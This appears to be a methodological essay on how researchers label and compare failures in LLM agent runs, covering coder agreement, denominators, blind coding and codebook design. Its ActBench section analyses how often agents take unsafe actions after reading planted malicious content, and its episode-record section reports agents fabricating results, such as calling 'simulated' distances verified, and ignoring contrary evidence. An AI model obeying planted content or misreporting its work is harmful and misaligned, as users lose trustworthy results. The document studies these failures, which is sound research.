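- **Shared responsibility.** In five runs two agents were at fault together. In the calendar attempt, the coordinating agent told the web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without saying so.
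- **No visible error.** In seven runs Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

Ma and colleagues were arguing for a debugging method that doesn't need such labels, and their own reading could also be wrong. But the original annotators were themselves unsure of 15–30% of their labels and initially disagreed on about 20%.

### Noise or different standards

A team can treat this disagreement as noise that arises because runs are long, coders get tired, and evidence for an error may be a hundred steps away from it. This view assumes that each run has one right answer, and the remedy is to add coders and take a majority vote.

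In and colleagues reject that view. They argue that a task can have several acceptable solutions and that experts mark different steps because they have different solutions in mind. In their example, one analyst thinks an agent should have searched the web first and marks the step where it wrote code instead. Another analyst thinks starting with code was sensible and finds the first mistake later. A majority vote would discard one of two reasonable diagnoses. In and colleagues therefore keep every marked step and rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so that developers start with the faults everyone saw.

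There is good evidence that standards differ. The air traffic controllers in the HERA field test regarded many of the observers' "errors" as normal work, and the missed fact check shows that even two published definitions can point to different steps. Agreement in MAST rose from 0.24 to 0.92 after the coders worked out a common standard, which also fits this reading. For MP-Bench, In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no common standard, so some of the disagreement follows from the instructions.

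Their other argument is weaker. They had GPT-5.1 diagnose the same runs several times, found that its answers differed in much the same way as the experts' did, and took this as further evidence of multiple perspectives. But only the random sampling changed between diagnoses, so the variation is much closer to noise than to a difference in standards. The seven Who&When labels with no visible error at the labelled step also look more like noise, as do marks that an expert would withdraw after a second look.

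Each reading is probably right about some of the steps, and a team can find out which by looking at the experts' reasons as well as their labels. If one expert writes that the agent should have searched the web and another that writing code was fine, they differ over standards. If one cites a tool result that the other never noticed, the disagreement comes from an oversight. In and colleagues collected these explanations but then had a model merge them into one text per step, which makes the two kinds of disagreement harder to tell apart. Asking the same experts to code some runs again after a few months would also help, because someone with a firm standard should mark mostly the same steps again, while careless marks should fall on different steps.

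The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Adding coders helps catch oversights, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should have searched the web first. The team has to write a rule for that into the codebook or accept more than one label for the same failure.

### What raises agreement

Like the railway analysts at CIRAS, coders who have argued over earlier cases will probably agree more on the next ones than newcomers would. When coders settle the final labels together, agreement on those labels is perfect by construction, so only the figures from before that discussion, which Chen and colleagues report, are evidence of how well the coders agree.

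**Dropping hard cases.** Qi and colleagues first labelled 110 programming runs. In 24 of them no two coders chose the same step, and they left these out because a benchmark needs one answer per run. They say so openly, but the published agreement covers only the other 86, where at least two coders agreed by definition. The raw figure of 66.7% implies that all three agreed in about half of those, or 43 runs. Putting the 24 back gives

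(86 × 66.7% + 24 × 0%) / 110 ≈ 52%.

Two coders would rarely pick the same step out of 120 by chance, so kappa would also fall to about 0.5. The 86 runs are the right set for testing a diagnostic program, while the 110 runs are the right set for measuring how often people can agree on why a programming agent failed. All three coders agreed in only about 39% of those 110 runs.

Zhao and colleagues had two people label all 1,184 of their failed runs, so sampling error is hardly a concern. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. But both people started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have raised their agreement, though they could change anything in it.

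A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose two coders would agree on half the runs if they worked alone. Now each of them accepts the draft without much thought 70% of the time, and otherwise judges independently and has an even chance of matching the other's label. Both accept the draft in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of runs, and they agree on half of the rest, so their agreement rises to

0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 ≈ 75%.

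Agreement rises by the same amount whether the draft is right or wrong. Kappa doesn't correct for this, because it subtracts only chance agreement. The coders in Zhao and colleagues' study may have been much more careful than the ones in this example. To find out, a team can count how often each coder changed the draft, or have some coders work without one.

TrajErrBench has the same weakness in a milder form. Its coders saw drafts from three models, along with the details of the failed tests or unmet requirements. Qi and colleagues checked whether the final labels just copied one model and found that they didn't, with matches ranging from 31% to 77%. But three suggestions can still narrow the choice from 120 steps to three. Two coders who each picked one of three different suggestions at random would agree a third of the time.

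### Models as coders

MAST's automated coder, o1, agreed with the human coders at a kappa of 0.58, which rose to 0.77 when Cemri and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt. The test used only the five runs from the third round, so the figure is at least as uncertain as the kappa between the human coders.

The 94% accuracy of o1 also overstates how well it identifies failures, because a program that marked every mode as absent would have been right about 84% of the time. With the examples, o1 found 77% of the modes that people had marked, and people had not marked about one in six of the modes it reported. That may be good enough for rough totals over hundreds of runs, but a developer who wants to know what happened in one run should check the label.

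Newer models do worse on a harder task. The table shows how often three of them chose the same decisive step as the majority of coders in TrajErrBench, first when given only the failed run and then as drafters that were also given the task specification and the details of the failure.

| Model | Customer service, run only | Customer service, with details | Programming, run only | Programming, with details |
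|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 64.5% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 76.8% | 17.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 53.2% | 10.5% | 55.8% |

The simplest explanation for the improvement is that a mistake is easier to find when you know which test failed. But the coders had read these drafts, so their judgements may also have moved towards the models'. The table can't separate these two explanations. Taken at face value, GPT-5.4's 55.8% on the programming runs is not so far below the 66.7% at which one human coder matched another.

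The contents of the prompt make a large difference elsewhere too. Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on part of Who&When from 6% to 24% just by numbering the steps and including the instructions that the human annotators had followed. Chen and colleagues let a model look through the complete record, including everything each agent had received as input. It named the right step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it saw only the agents' outputs. Some of a model's apparent errors of judgement are therefore due to missing information, and human coders who work from the same incomplete records have the same problem. These tests all used models that have since been surpassed, but stronger models would still lack any inputs that weren't saved.

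Uncertain labels also limit how well any model can appear to do. In the 15 Who&When runs that Ma and colleagues found clear, GPT-5 matched the published step 53% of the time, compared with 7% in the 14 uncertain ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 24%. The uncertain runs may be harder, and 7% of 14 runs is a single run. Even so, small gains on such a benchmark mean little. *ReCast* reports an improvement of 9.2 percentage points on the hand-crafted part of Who&When, which is about five of its 58 runs. Ma and colleagues found doubtful labels in 14 of the 29 runs they checked.

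In and colleagues go further and blame the benchmarks for the belief that models are bad at diagnosing runs. They had each model diagnose a run three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared the ranking with the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-crafted systems, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on shorter runs from automatically assembled teams, where guessing scored 0.31. These scores are much better than chance, but a model gets credit for naming any step that an expert marked, so the measure is more forgiving than a test with one right answer. This change of measure explains part of the contrast with earlier results.

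### Votes among models

Since a single model is unreliable, it's tempting to ask several and go with the majority. Suppose three models each decide correctly whether a label applies in 70% of runs. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

of runs. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right in only 70%. The vote would then be unanimous every time, including in the 30% of runs where it's wrong, and kappa between the models would be a perfect 1.

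Asking one model three times is closer to the second case. In and colleagues found that repeated answers from the same model disagreed much less than answers from different models. Three different models, each asked once, did better on the hand-crafted systems, scoring 0.48 to 0.50 compared with 0.44 for the best single model asked three times. The gain was smaller on the other runs, where the mixed models scored 0.79 to 0.82 compared with 0.79 for the single model.

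Different models can still make the same errors, because they learn from much of the same text and read the same record. In the 25 Who&When runs where a script supplied the final answer, the human annotators still had to name a responsible agent. A panel of models given the same instruction would also have to name one, however many models it included.

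## Comparing failure profiles across systems

A system's failure profile is the distribution of failure labels over its runs. Developers compare profiles to choose between systems or to see whether a new version has fixed an old problem, and they usually make claims such as "system A fails by cause X more often than system B". Besides accurate labels, such a claim requires that both counts use the same denominator, that both systems have similar chances to fail by X, and that the coders are about equally good at spotting X in each. If X is supposed to explain the failures, developers also have to check how often it occurs in successful runs.

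"System" has to mean the model and harness together. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that comparing one coding harness running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another running DeepSeek-V3 can't show whether a difference in behaviour comes from the model or the harness. Researchers who want to attribute a difference to the model have to keep the harness the same.

### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a developer revises a harness so that its tools fail less often, then counts the runs that failed because the agent misread a tool's error message. Suppose also that every misreading makes its run fail, and that no run contains more than one.

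| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Failed runs | 50 | 20 |
| Failures from a misread message | 20 | 12 |
| **Share of failed runs** | **40%** | **60%** |
| **Rate over all runs** | **20%** | **12%** |
| Steps | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| **Rate per 1,000 steps** | **10** | **3** |
| Error messages received | 100 | 40 |
| **Rate per error message** | **20%** | **30%** |

Misreadings now cause a larger share of failures, but only because other failures fell faster, from 30 to 8. Misreadings have become less common per run but more common per error message, perhaps because the remaining messages are the confusing ones.

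These figures serve different purposes. A customer who wants to know how often a misreading will ruin a run needs the rate over all runs. A developer deciding what to repair next can use the share of failed runs caused by misreadings. Someone studying how well the agent reads error messages needs the rate per opportunity for the error, which here means per error message received. The rate per step is the least useful, because an agent can lower it by taking more steps.

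In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that debate a question before answering. Giving the agents retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Consensus errors, such as agreeing too early, appeared in a larger share of failed debates when agents had tools, but were rarer overall with retrieval.

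Published failure profiles use several denominators. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, reports each type of failure as a share of failed trials. Incomplete answers to the user made up 24.7% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures and 10.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's. If, hypothetically, DeepSeek failed in 20% of trials and Claude in 50%, the two would give incomplete answers about equally often, in 4.9% and 5.1% of trials.

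*UniACE* (2026) allows several labels per failed run and divides each category's count by the total number of labels, so a coder who adds a second label to a run lowers the share of every other category. *Aegis* (2025) counts only the first unsuccessful subtask in each failed run and leaves out errors that the agent corrected. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) divides every count by the size of the whole test set, so readers can compare the rates between versions of a harness. If researchers publish the number of runs, failures and labelled cases, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

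### What each system could get wrong

An agent that works alone can't make errors that involve other agents, such as ignoring another agent's message. In the MAST collection, 32.3% of the labels concerned misalignment between agents. If a single-agent system made all the other errors in the same proportions, verification errors would make up 34.7% of its labels instead of 23.5%, even though it checked its work no worse. To compare single-agent and multi-agent systems, researchers should leave out the categories that only one of the systems can show, or calculate each category's rate over all runs.

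The task also limits which errors an agent can make. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HORIZON, which tests agents on increasingly long tasks with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. In the robot tasks, 94.9% of failures were planning errors, but planning was almost the only thing the agent could get wrong. Its whole job was to write a plan using four permitted actions, and the simulator then carried out the plan. The agent received the positions of the objects at the start, and had no later turns in which to forget an instruction or overlook a change.

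Difficulty can distort a comparison even when every agent faces the same kind of task. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 13% to 83% longer than successful ones for two coding agents on two benchmarks. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied records of 19 agents attempting the same 500 programming tasks, 416 of which were solved by some agents but not others. When they compared successes and failures on the same task, the failed runs tended to be shorter. Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, which explains why failed runs were longer in the first study.

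Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that comparing different agents on one task also has a weakness, because the agents that succeed may be better and also work for longer. Run length is therefore poor evidence of what causes success or failure. The order of work was more informative. Agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into validation succeeded more consistently.

### The ActBench measurement

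The safety benchmark ActBench tests whether agents take unsafe actions when someone has planted malicious content in the material they read. Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked which sources carried the content that led to unsafe actions. They could label the source in 266 of the 300 tasks and sorted these into two groups.

| | Replies from online services | Local files, memory and tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
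| Tasks | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Runs under attack | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Runs with an unsafe action | 7,810 | 1,389 |
| Share of all unsafe runs | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Unsafe runs as a share of runs under attack | 57.9% | 56.5% |

The 84.9% share mostly reflects how the benchmark was built, because its developers put the malicious content in replies from online services in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. The share is not good evidence that agents are especially likely to be misled by those replies, and the rates in the last row are almost equal.

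Pakhomov and Nijkamp also calculated an odds ratio, which compares unsafe runs per safe run in the two groups. A value of 1 means no difference. From the raw counts it is

(7,810 / 5,690) / (1,389 / 1,071) ≈ 1.06.

After adjustment for the type of harmful behaviour and the method of attack, the estimate was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data therefore show no clear difference, but they don't rule out a large one. The interval is wide despite the 15,960 runs because these come from only 266 tasks, and runs of the same task tend to be similar.

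Dividing by opportunities didn't settle which source was more dangerous. Pakhomov and Nijkamp searched each run for the point where the agent first met the malicious content, and found it in 96.7% of the runs with service replies but only 69.3% of the runs with local sources. Among the runs where they found it, 58.5% of the service runs and 65.8% of the local runs were unsafe, so local sources now looked more dangerous. But 35% of the local runs where they found no such point also ended in an unsafe action, which suggests that the search had missed some encounters. Before looking at the results, they had required the search to succeed in at least 70% of the runs in each group. They declared the measurement unusable because the local runs fell just short.

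The two groups of tasks also differed without any attack. In the harmless versions, agents failed 13.5% of the time on tasks with service replies and 8.8% on the others.

### When coders miss more in one system

Two numbers describe a coder's mistakes on a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity is the share of runs with cause X that the coder labels X, and specificity is the share of runs without X that the coder correctly leaves unlabelled. If *p* is the true rate of X, the coder will report a rate of

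*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose X occurs in 30% of system A's runs and 10% of system B's. The coder has a sensitivity of 0.62 and a specificity of 0.95 for both systems. The reported rate for system A is 0.30 × 0.62 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 22.1%. The table also includes a case in which the coder finds X much more easily in system B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
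| True rate | 30% | 10% |
| Reported rate, sensitivity 0.62 for both | 22.1% | 10.7% |
| Reported rate, sensitivity 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B | 12.5% | 13.5% |

When sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems, the measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 11, but the order stays the same. When sensitivity is unequal, system B appears slightly worse than system A, although it fails by X a third as often. Sensitivity could easily differ in this way if system B's agent writes out its reasoning and system A's doesn't, or if only system B's harness saves the model's inputs. Coding more runs would not help, because the coder would keep missing the same kind of case.

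Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For system A in the last row, this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.3 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.25 = 30%. For system B it is 0.085 / 0.85 = 10%.

The correction needs a separate sensitivity and specificity for each system, measured on runs like those in the comparison and against labels the researchers have good reason to trust. Researchers can't derive these values from a single kappa for the whole study. Sensitivity and specificity must also add to more than 1, since otherwise the coder's labels are no better than guesses.

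Small samples make the corrected figure very uncertain. Suppose researchers estimate system A's sensitivity from 30 runs known to contain X, of which the coder found nine. The true sensitivity could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.48, and the corrected rate anywhere from about 17% to 64%. This range doesn't include the sampling error in *q* or the uncertainty about specificity. When sensitivity is low, improving the records or the definition of X is usually better than relying on the formula.

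Researchers can at least prevent a system's name from influencing how coders classify its failures. *Trace-to-Architecture* had Claude Opus 5 label shuffled, anonymised trajectories for two categories that require judgement, and used mechanical rules to assign five others. For example, an episode counted as a loop if ten consecutive steps left the score unchanged and used at most three distinct actions, none of them waiting. Such rules apply identically to every system. However, anonymising a trajectory does not recover reasoning that the agent never wrote down.

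### Successful runs as a contrast set

A profile drawn only from failures can't show whether an error distinguishes failures from successes. Pitre and colleagues therefore compared failed debates with 500 debates that ended in the right answer. A model coded the successful debates without seeing the grade or the reference answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
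|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Recovery or correction | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus or decision | 51% | 93% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors appear in a third of the failures and are just as common in the successes. Someone who read only the failures would miss this and might start the repairs with those errors. Pitre and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the agents recover from their mistakes. This fits the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, in which signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs. Equal prevalence doesn't make reasoning errors harmless, because they may have started many of the failures and been repaired in the successes.

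The larger gaps are harder to interpret because the two columns come from different procedures. Only the instructions for coding the failures stated that the debate had gone wrong. Communication errors were more common in the successes (34.6% against 18.4%), which Pitre and colleagues attribute mostly to minor issues that only the blind procedure picked up. The two procedures were therefore not equally sensitive, and Pitre and colleagues sensibly interpret only the large gaps.

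Even large gaps between systems may partly reflect how failures were labeled. A coder who knows the final answer was wrong is more likely to label agreement as premature. Some labels also refer to the outcome. The definition of failed recovery after disagreement mentions the correct final answer, so a coder who doesn't know the outcome can't apply it as written.

Another of their experiments suggests how much this could matter. To train a program that predicts errors, Pitre and colleagues paired 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect ones on the same questions, and a model coded all 304 without knowing which were correct. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates, so the gap between 20% and 71% almost disappeared. Blind coding may explain this, but the experiment also used a more explicit definition and matched the debates by question,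 so we can't tell which change was responsible.

To compare successes and failures fairly, one coder should read both in random order, with the same instructions and without seeing the grades. Blinding is often incomplete because a coder may work out the outcome from the last few steps. It may help to hide those steps when the coder is coding an early error, and to ask the coder to guess the outcome afterwards. If the guesses are nearly always right, the coding was not effectively blind.

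### HORIZON, TRACE and the IBM study

HORIZON publishes the totals needed to convert shares into rates. The models are old, but the comparison is a useful test of the method.

| | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,718 | 1,414 |
| Failed runs | 1,145 (67%) | 850 (60%) |
| Planning errors, share of failures | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Planning errors, rate over all runs | 43% | 28% |
| Memory limits, share of failures | 18.3% | 2.2% |
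| Memory limits, rate over all runs | 12% | 1% |

The choice of denominator hardly matters here because the models failed about equally often. The tasks are a bigger problem. All the labelled database and robot runs came from GPT-5-mini, so only its profile includes the tasks on which planning was almost the only possible error. For the website and operating system tasks, Wang, Bai and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved, then lengthened them. This removed the basic difficulties GPT-5-mini would have had, but not those Claude would have had. This selection could explain some of Claude's errors in reading the environment (32.5% of its failures) or following instructions (16.5%).

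The data are also inconsistent. One chart gives the same totals but labels the models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the same 1,995 failures, the shares by model imply about 1,138 planning errors, whereas the shares by task type imply about 1,022. The two calculations nearly agree for memory limits, at about 230.

A model assigned the labels, and Wang, Bai and colleagues checked it against one person's labels on 40 failed runs (kappa 0.84). Agreement between two experts was lower (0.61). Forty runs across seven categories are too few to estimate the labelling model's sensitivity for each category and system. The difference in memory errors is probably too large to be an artefact of the labelling, and it also appears within the website tasks alone (10.6% of GPT-5-mini's failures against 2.0% of Claude's). The difference in planning errors is much less certain.

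*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, analyses around 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks. It sorts failures into problems with plans and actions, with monitoring, and with evaluating the outcome, and reports that certain patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. Recurrence is easier to establish than a difference in rates, because it doesn't require detecting failures equally well in every system. But almost any agent has to plan, monitor its progress and judge the result, so failures in such broad categories would probably recur whatever their causes. The paper attributes the patterns to poor agent capabilities, but recurrence alone doesn't establish that cause. An unclear tool message, for example, could make several models miss the same problem.

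*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to meeting the conditions. The researchers applied MAST to 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in computer systems. They used three models with the same harness and coded successful runs as well as failed ones. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. They conclude that when stronger models fail, the problems are more isolated and easier to fix.

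That may be true, but longer runs give an agent more chances to make errors, and the averages don't account for length. The mix of tasks in the failed runs also differs between models, because a weak model fails on easy tasks as well as hard ones, while a strong model fails mostly on hard ones. A better comparison would use only tasks that all three models failed and report the length of each run.

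Coding the successful runs was worthwhile because it confirmed that step repetition is weak evidence of a cause, since over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs contained it. The separation of "fatal" from "recoverable" modes is less convincing. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure and their most prominent fatal flaw, but they also list it among the modes from which agents can recover. A mode can be more common in failed runs without determining the outcome, but such a mode shouldn't be called "fatal". They also don't say whether the coder knew each run's outcome. This matters for a label like "incorrect verification", because an agent that declares a wrong diagnosis correct has almost by definition verified it incorrectly.

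Sebin and colleagues' most convincing result concerns lost conversation history, which they found in 24% of runs with GPT-OSS-120B, 7% with Kimi K2 and none with Gemini 3 Flash. With about 100 runs per model, the difference between 24% and zero is far too large to be chance. Other results don't transfer well to different systems. Reasoning-action mismatch, which they found in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, belongs to MAST's category of inter-agent misalignment. Sebin and colleagues widen that category to include an agent's interactions with its environment, so their totals for it can't be compared with totals from teams of agents.

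### Dekker's objection to error counts

Dekker opposes counting errors as a measure of safety, even when researchers do it carefully. His article on doctors and gun owners begins with a deliberately absurd calculation. Medical errors were estimated to kill up to 98,000 people a year in the United States. The country had about 700,000 doctors at the time, which gives 0.14 deaths per doctor. Its 80 million gun owners caused about 1,500 accidental deaths a year, or 0.000019 per owner. By this calculation, doctors are about 7,500 times as dangerous as gun owners.

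The denominator is an obvious flaw, since doctors treat sick people all day and most guns are idle most of the time. But Dekker would not be satisfied with deaths per treatment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Counting assumes that errors exist independently of the people who look for them.
2. In practice, the categories help to create what observers find. In one aviation scheme, a pilot who enters the wrong altitude in the flight computer may have made a "procedure error" or a "proficiency error", and the act fits both.
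3. Refining the categories can't remove this problem, because the refined categories also embody someone's view of how the work should go.
4. Counting also assumes that fewer errors mean more safety, which Dekker considers unsupported by evidence.
5. People create safety by adapting to conflicting goals and unexpected hazards, and a count of deviations leaves this out.

Dekker would instead examine how an organisation thinks about risk. One warning sign is that its members dismiss an accident elsewhere because the other organisation had different equipment or managers. Another is that they treat past success as proof that no hazard exists. He admits that such signs are no more objective than errors.

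The first three steps go too far if they mean that no count can be better than another. Whether an agent deleted a file doesn't depend on the observer's theory, though whether the deletion was an error may depend on it. The fourth step is stronger, and agent runs support it. Over 90% of the successful debates contained errors, so a count of errors would be a poor guide to which debates ended well. Like a pass-or-fail score, a count also doesn't reflect how severe the errors were.

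Counts can still guide repair even if they don't measure safety. A developer only needs to know that a group of failures is large and might share a remedy. A different *TRACE* (2026), a method for training agents on the abilities they lack, uses failures in this way. In all ten independent analyses, it identified the same three weaknesses: reasoning about structured data, completing tasks with several steps, and checking preconditions. A few such weaknesses accounted for most of the failed tasks, so training could concentrate on them.

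The developer can then test the repair by running the same tasks again. If the labelled failures become rarer and the overall failure rate falls too, the count was useful, even if one doubts that errors are real. If the labelled failures become rarer but the overall rate doesn't fall, the agent may be failing in some other way, or the coder may no longer recognise the original failure. A successful repair doesn't show that the system is safe, because the count leaves out hazards that the test tasks never exposed.

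## Building and testing a codebook

Developers who want to compare failure counts before and after a repair need to use the same codebook for both. The order of the steps in building it matters because the purpose determines which categories are worth having, and a reliability test is of little use while the definitions are still changing. Researchers have often measured how well coders agree but have seldom compared two ways of building a codebook. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running agents that write software, acknowledges that no controlled result shows that building categories from one's own runs improves an agent, but recommends doing so because other people can check how the categories arose.

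### Purpose and stopping rule

A team should begin by writing down who will use the labels and what for. In *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues tried out a scheme for classifying accidents on guided outdoor activities such as kayaking and abseiling, part of an Australian project called UPLOADS. They wanted risk managers to be able to use it with minimal training, and they wanted totals detailed enough to suggest preventive measures without further coding. They concluded that pursuing either goal partly compromised the other. A team that ranks its goals at the start will know which one to give up if they conflict.

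The purpose also determines the stopping rule. For a team that maintains a harness, the rule might be to record a condition if the saved record contains evidence of it and the team or the model's developer could change it.

The codebook also needs a rule for choosing the main fault when a run contains several. Wang and colleagues choose the earliest candidate fault whose consequences reach the final failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses the first upstream failure that "materially changed the available path to success". Suppose an agent records the wrong file name at step 3 and therefore deletes the only copy of an important file at step 8. The first rule selects step 3, but under the second a coder could argue for step 8, because the task was still possible until then. Either rule is workable if the codebook includes a close case like this one.

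### From open notes to categories

The next step is to read runs and take notes without a list of categories, as Barke and colleagues did. The runs should come from the system that the codebook is for. Accident research provides some evidence for this. *Towards Human Factor Taxonomy with Cognitive Generic Terms* (Baziuk, Rivera and Núñez Mc Leod, 2014) cites an attempt to apply HFACS, an aviation taxonomy, to 60 US Navy diving accidents. Only 38 of the 69 human factors fitted its categories. Published lists are still useful as a check. An early taxonomy described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* left out the failures that dominated the project's own runs, although public taxonomies had related categories.

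The guide repeats a recommendation to start with at least 100 runs. According to the guide, nobody has measured whether this is the right number. If a kind of failure occurs in 3% of runs, the chance that 100 runs contain no example of it is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. If it occurs in 1% of runs, the chance is 37%. A sample of 100 runs will therefore reveal most of the common kinds of failure but miss many rare ones, which may include the most serious.

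The team then groups the notes, keeping descriptions of behaviour separate from suspected causes, and tries the draft categories on runs that it set aside before reading anything. It should count the failures that fit no category and the categories that nobody uses. If the team revises a definition to suit these runs, it can no longer use them to test that definition. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), for example, three experts independently labelled 50 of 800 research runs, and the categories were then refined until the experts agreed. This is a good way to improve definitions, but testing whether they work would require other runs.

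### Categories from AutoTraceGT

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automate the reading and grouping with a program called AutoTraceGT. It consists of four language-model agents:

1. One reads each run in chunks and writes short codes for what happened, each with its location and a quotation.
2. Another groups the codes from a batch of 30 runs into categories.
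3. A manager compares these with the existing codebook, then adds, merges, splits or flags categories and logs its reasons.
4. When new categories make up less than 20% of the manager's decisions in two successive rounds, the last agent writes an overall account of the behaviour.

Lu and colleagues compared the results with the failure types in Zhu and colleagues' hand-built AgentErrorTaxonomy. They also tried a simpler method, in which a model read as many runs as would fit in its input and listed categories in a single pass.

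| Tasks | Human-made failure types recovered by AutoTraceGT | Recovered in a single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Household simulation | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| General assistant tasks | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| Online shopping | 90.9% | 63.6% |

Repeated rounds evidently help, but the exact percentages are doubtful. The human lists contained 15, 11 and 10 types, and none of AutoTraceGT's three percentages works out to a whole number of types. GPT-5 judged what counted as a match, and was probably too strict. Two graduate students checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with each other on 87. They overruled GPT-5 on eight of those 87, and seven of the eight were matches it had missed.

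AutoTraceGT also produced 17 categories with no human-made counterpart, such as announcing a change of plan and then carrying on as before. Both students considered all 17 to be real behaviours, and both regarded 14 of them as failures.

The comparison used the same runs that the human annotators had read, so it doesn't show that the categories fit new runs. Lu and colleagues held runs back for another test, in which they labelled the first half of each run and used the labels to predict whether it would fail. With each of four models, AutoTraceGT's categories predicted failure better on software tasks, but worse on customer service tasks, than a codebook that a model had written from a few examples.

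The stopping rule is also fairly loose. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs has a 30% chance of not appearing in the last two batches, and the program can stop while up to a fifth of the manager's decisions are still adding categories. The manager also tends to merge proposals rather than add categories. In one codebook, "edit application errors" grew from 9 supporting examples to 84 as the manager merged ten other proposals into it. The category now includes edits to the wrong file, duplicate insertions and broken syntax, which Hollnagel's phenotypes would separate. A person can use the log to find and undo these merges.

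Lu and colleagues call the codebooks reproducible because repeated runs of the program produced similar ones, with an average similarity of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is identical. But even codebooks for different tasks or from different models had a median similarity of 0.79. More importantly, these scores measure how similar the codebooks are, not whether two coders would assign the same label to an agent run. AutoTraceGT is a cheap source of candidate categories, at less than $2 per codebook with a small model. Lu and colleagues advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

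### The episode record

Once a team has categories, it has to arrange them in fields so that a coder can record both a symptom and a cause. The most developed example is the episode record that Wang and colleagues used for their 95 failed runs. An episode is the chain from a candidate fault to its consequences. The full protocol has 38 fields and is about four pages long. The table shows the main fields.

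| Field | What the coder records | Result in the 95 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Step, phase of work, state affected and kind of fault | 58 began during planning or execution |
| Propagation | How later steps reused the error | Median of 5 links |
| Symptom | Where the wrong output became final or the run ended | 72 wrong outputs, 23 runs without an answer |
| Contrary evidence | Anything earlier that contradicted the error, and what became of it | Present in 68 runs; agents acted on it in 7 |
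| Detection | Who or what noticed a deviation | Noticed in 29 runs |
| Response | What followed, and whether it removed the error | 34 responses; 4 removed part of the error, none all of it |
| Controls | Safeguards that could have seen and reached the error | An independent judge in 70 runs |

The fields for evidence and response are especially useful to developers. In 19 runs, an agent explicitly acknowledged the contrary evidence and carried on regardless. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Better search tools would not have helped there, because the agent already had the evidence. The entries for controls are weaker, since they are judgements about what might have worked and nobody has rerun the tasks.

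The record also separates runs that share a symptom. Wang and colleagues gave 44 runs the MAST label "incorrect verification". The underlying faults were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. A developer would need to check something different in each group.

### The kind of fault, and the pilot

Coders in the pilot disagreed about the kind of fault, so Wang and colleagues wrote a short decision tree. Its main questions are:

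1. Was the task description defective from the start, in a way the agent could not have known? If so, the fault is one of *specification* (4 runs).
2. Did the agent assert something it had not observed, or pass a placeholder to a tool as if it were real? This is *fabrication* (25 runs).
3. Did the agent misread or drop an observation that was in its input? This is *integration* (10 runs).
4. Did the agent choose wrongly although it had adequate information? This is a *decision* fault (40 runs).

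Faults in tools, outside systems and handoffs between agents have their own labels: *interface* (7 runs), *environment* (1) and *coordination* (8).

The third question is a good one because a coder can often answer it from the saved input. The fourth is less satisfactory because "decision", the largest group, means only that the agent chose badly when it could have chosen well. That label rules out some explanations but doesn't explain the choice, so a codebook needs a separate field for the reason.

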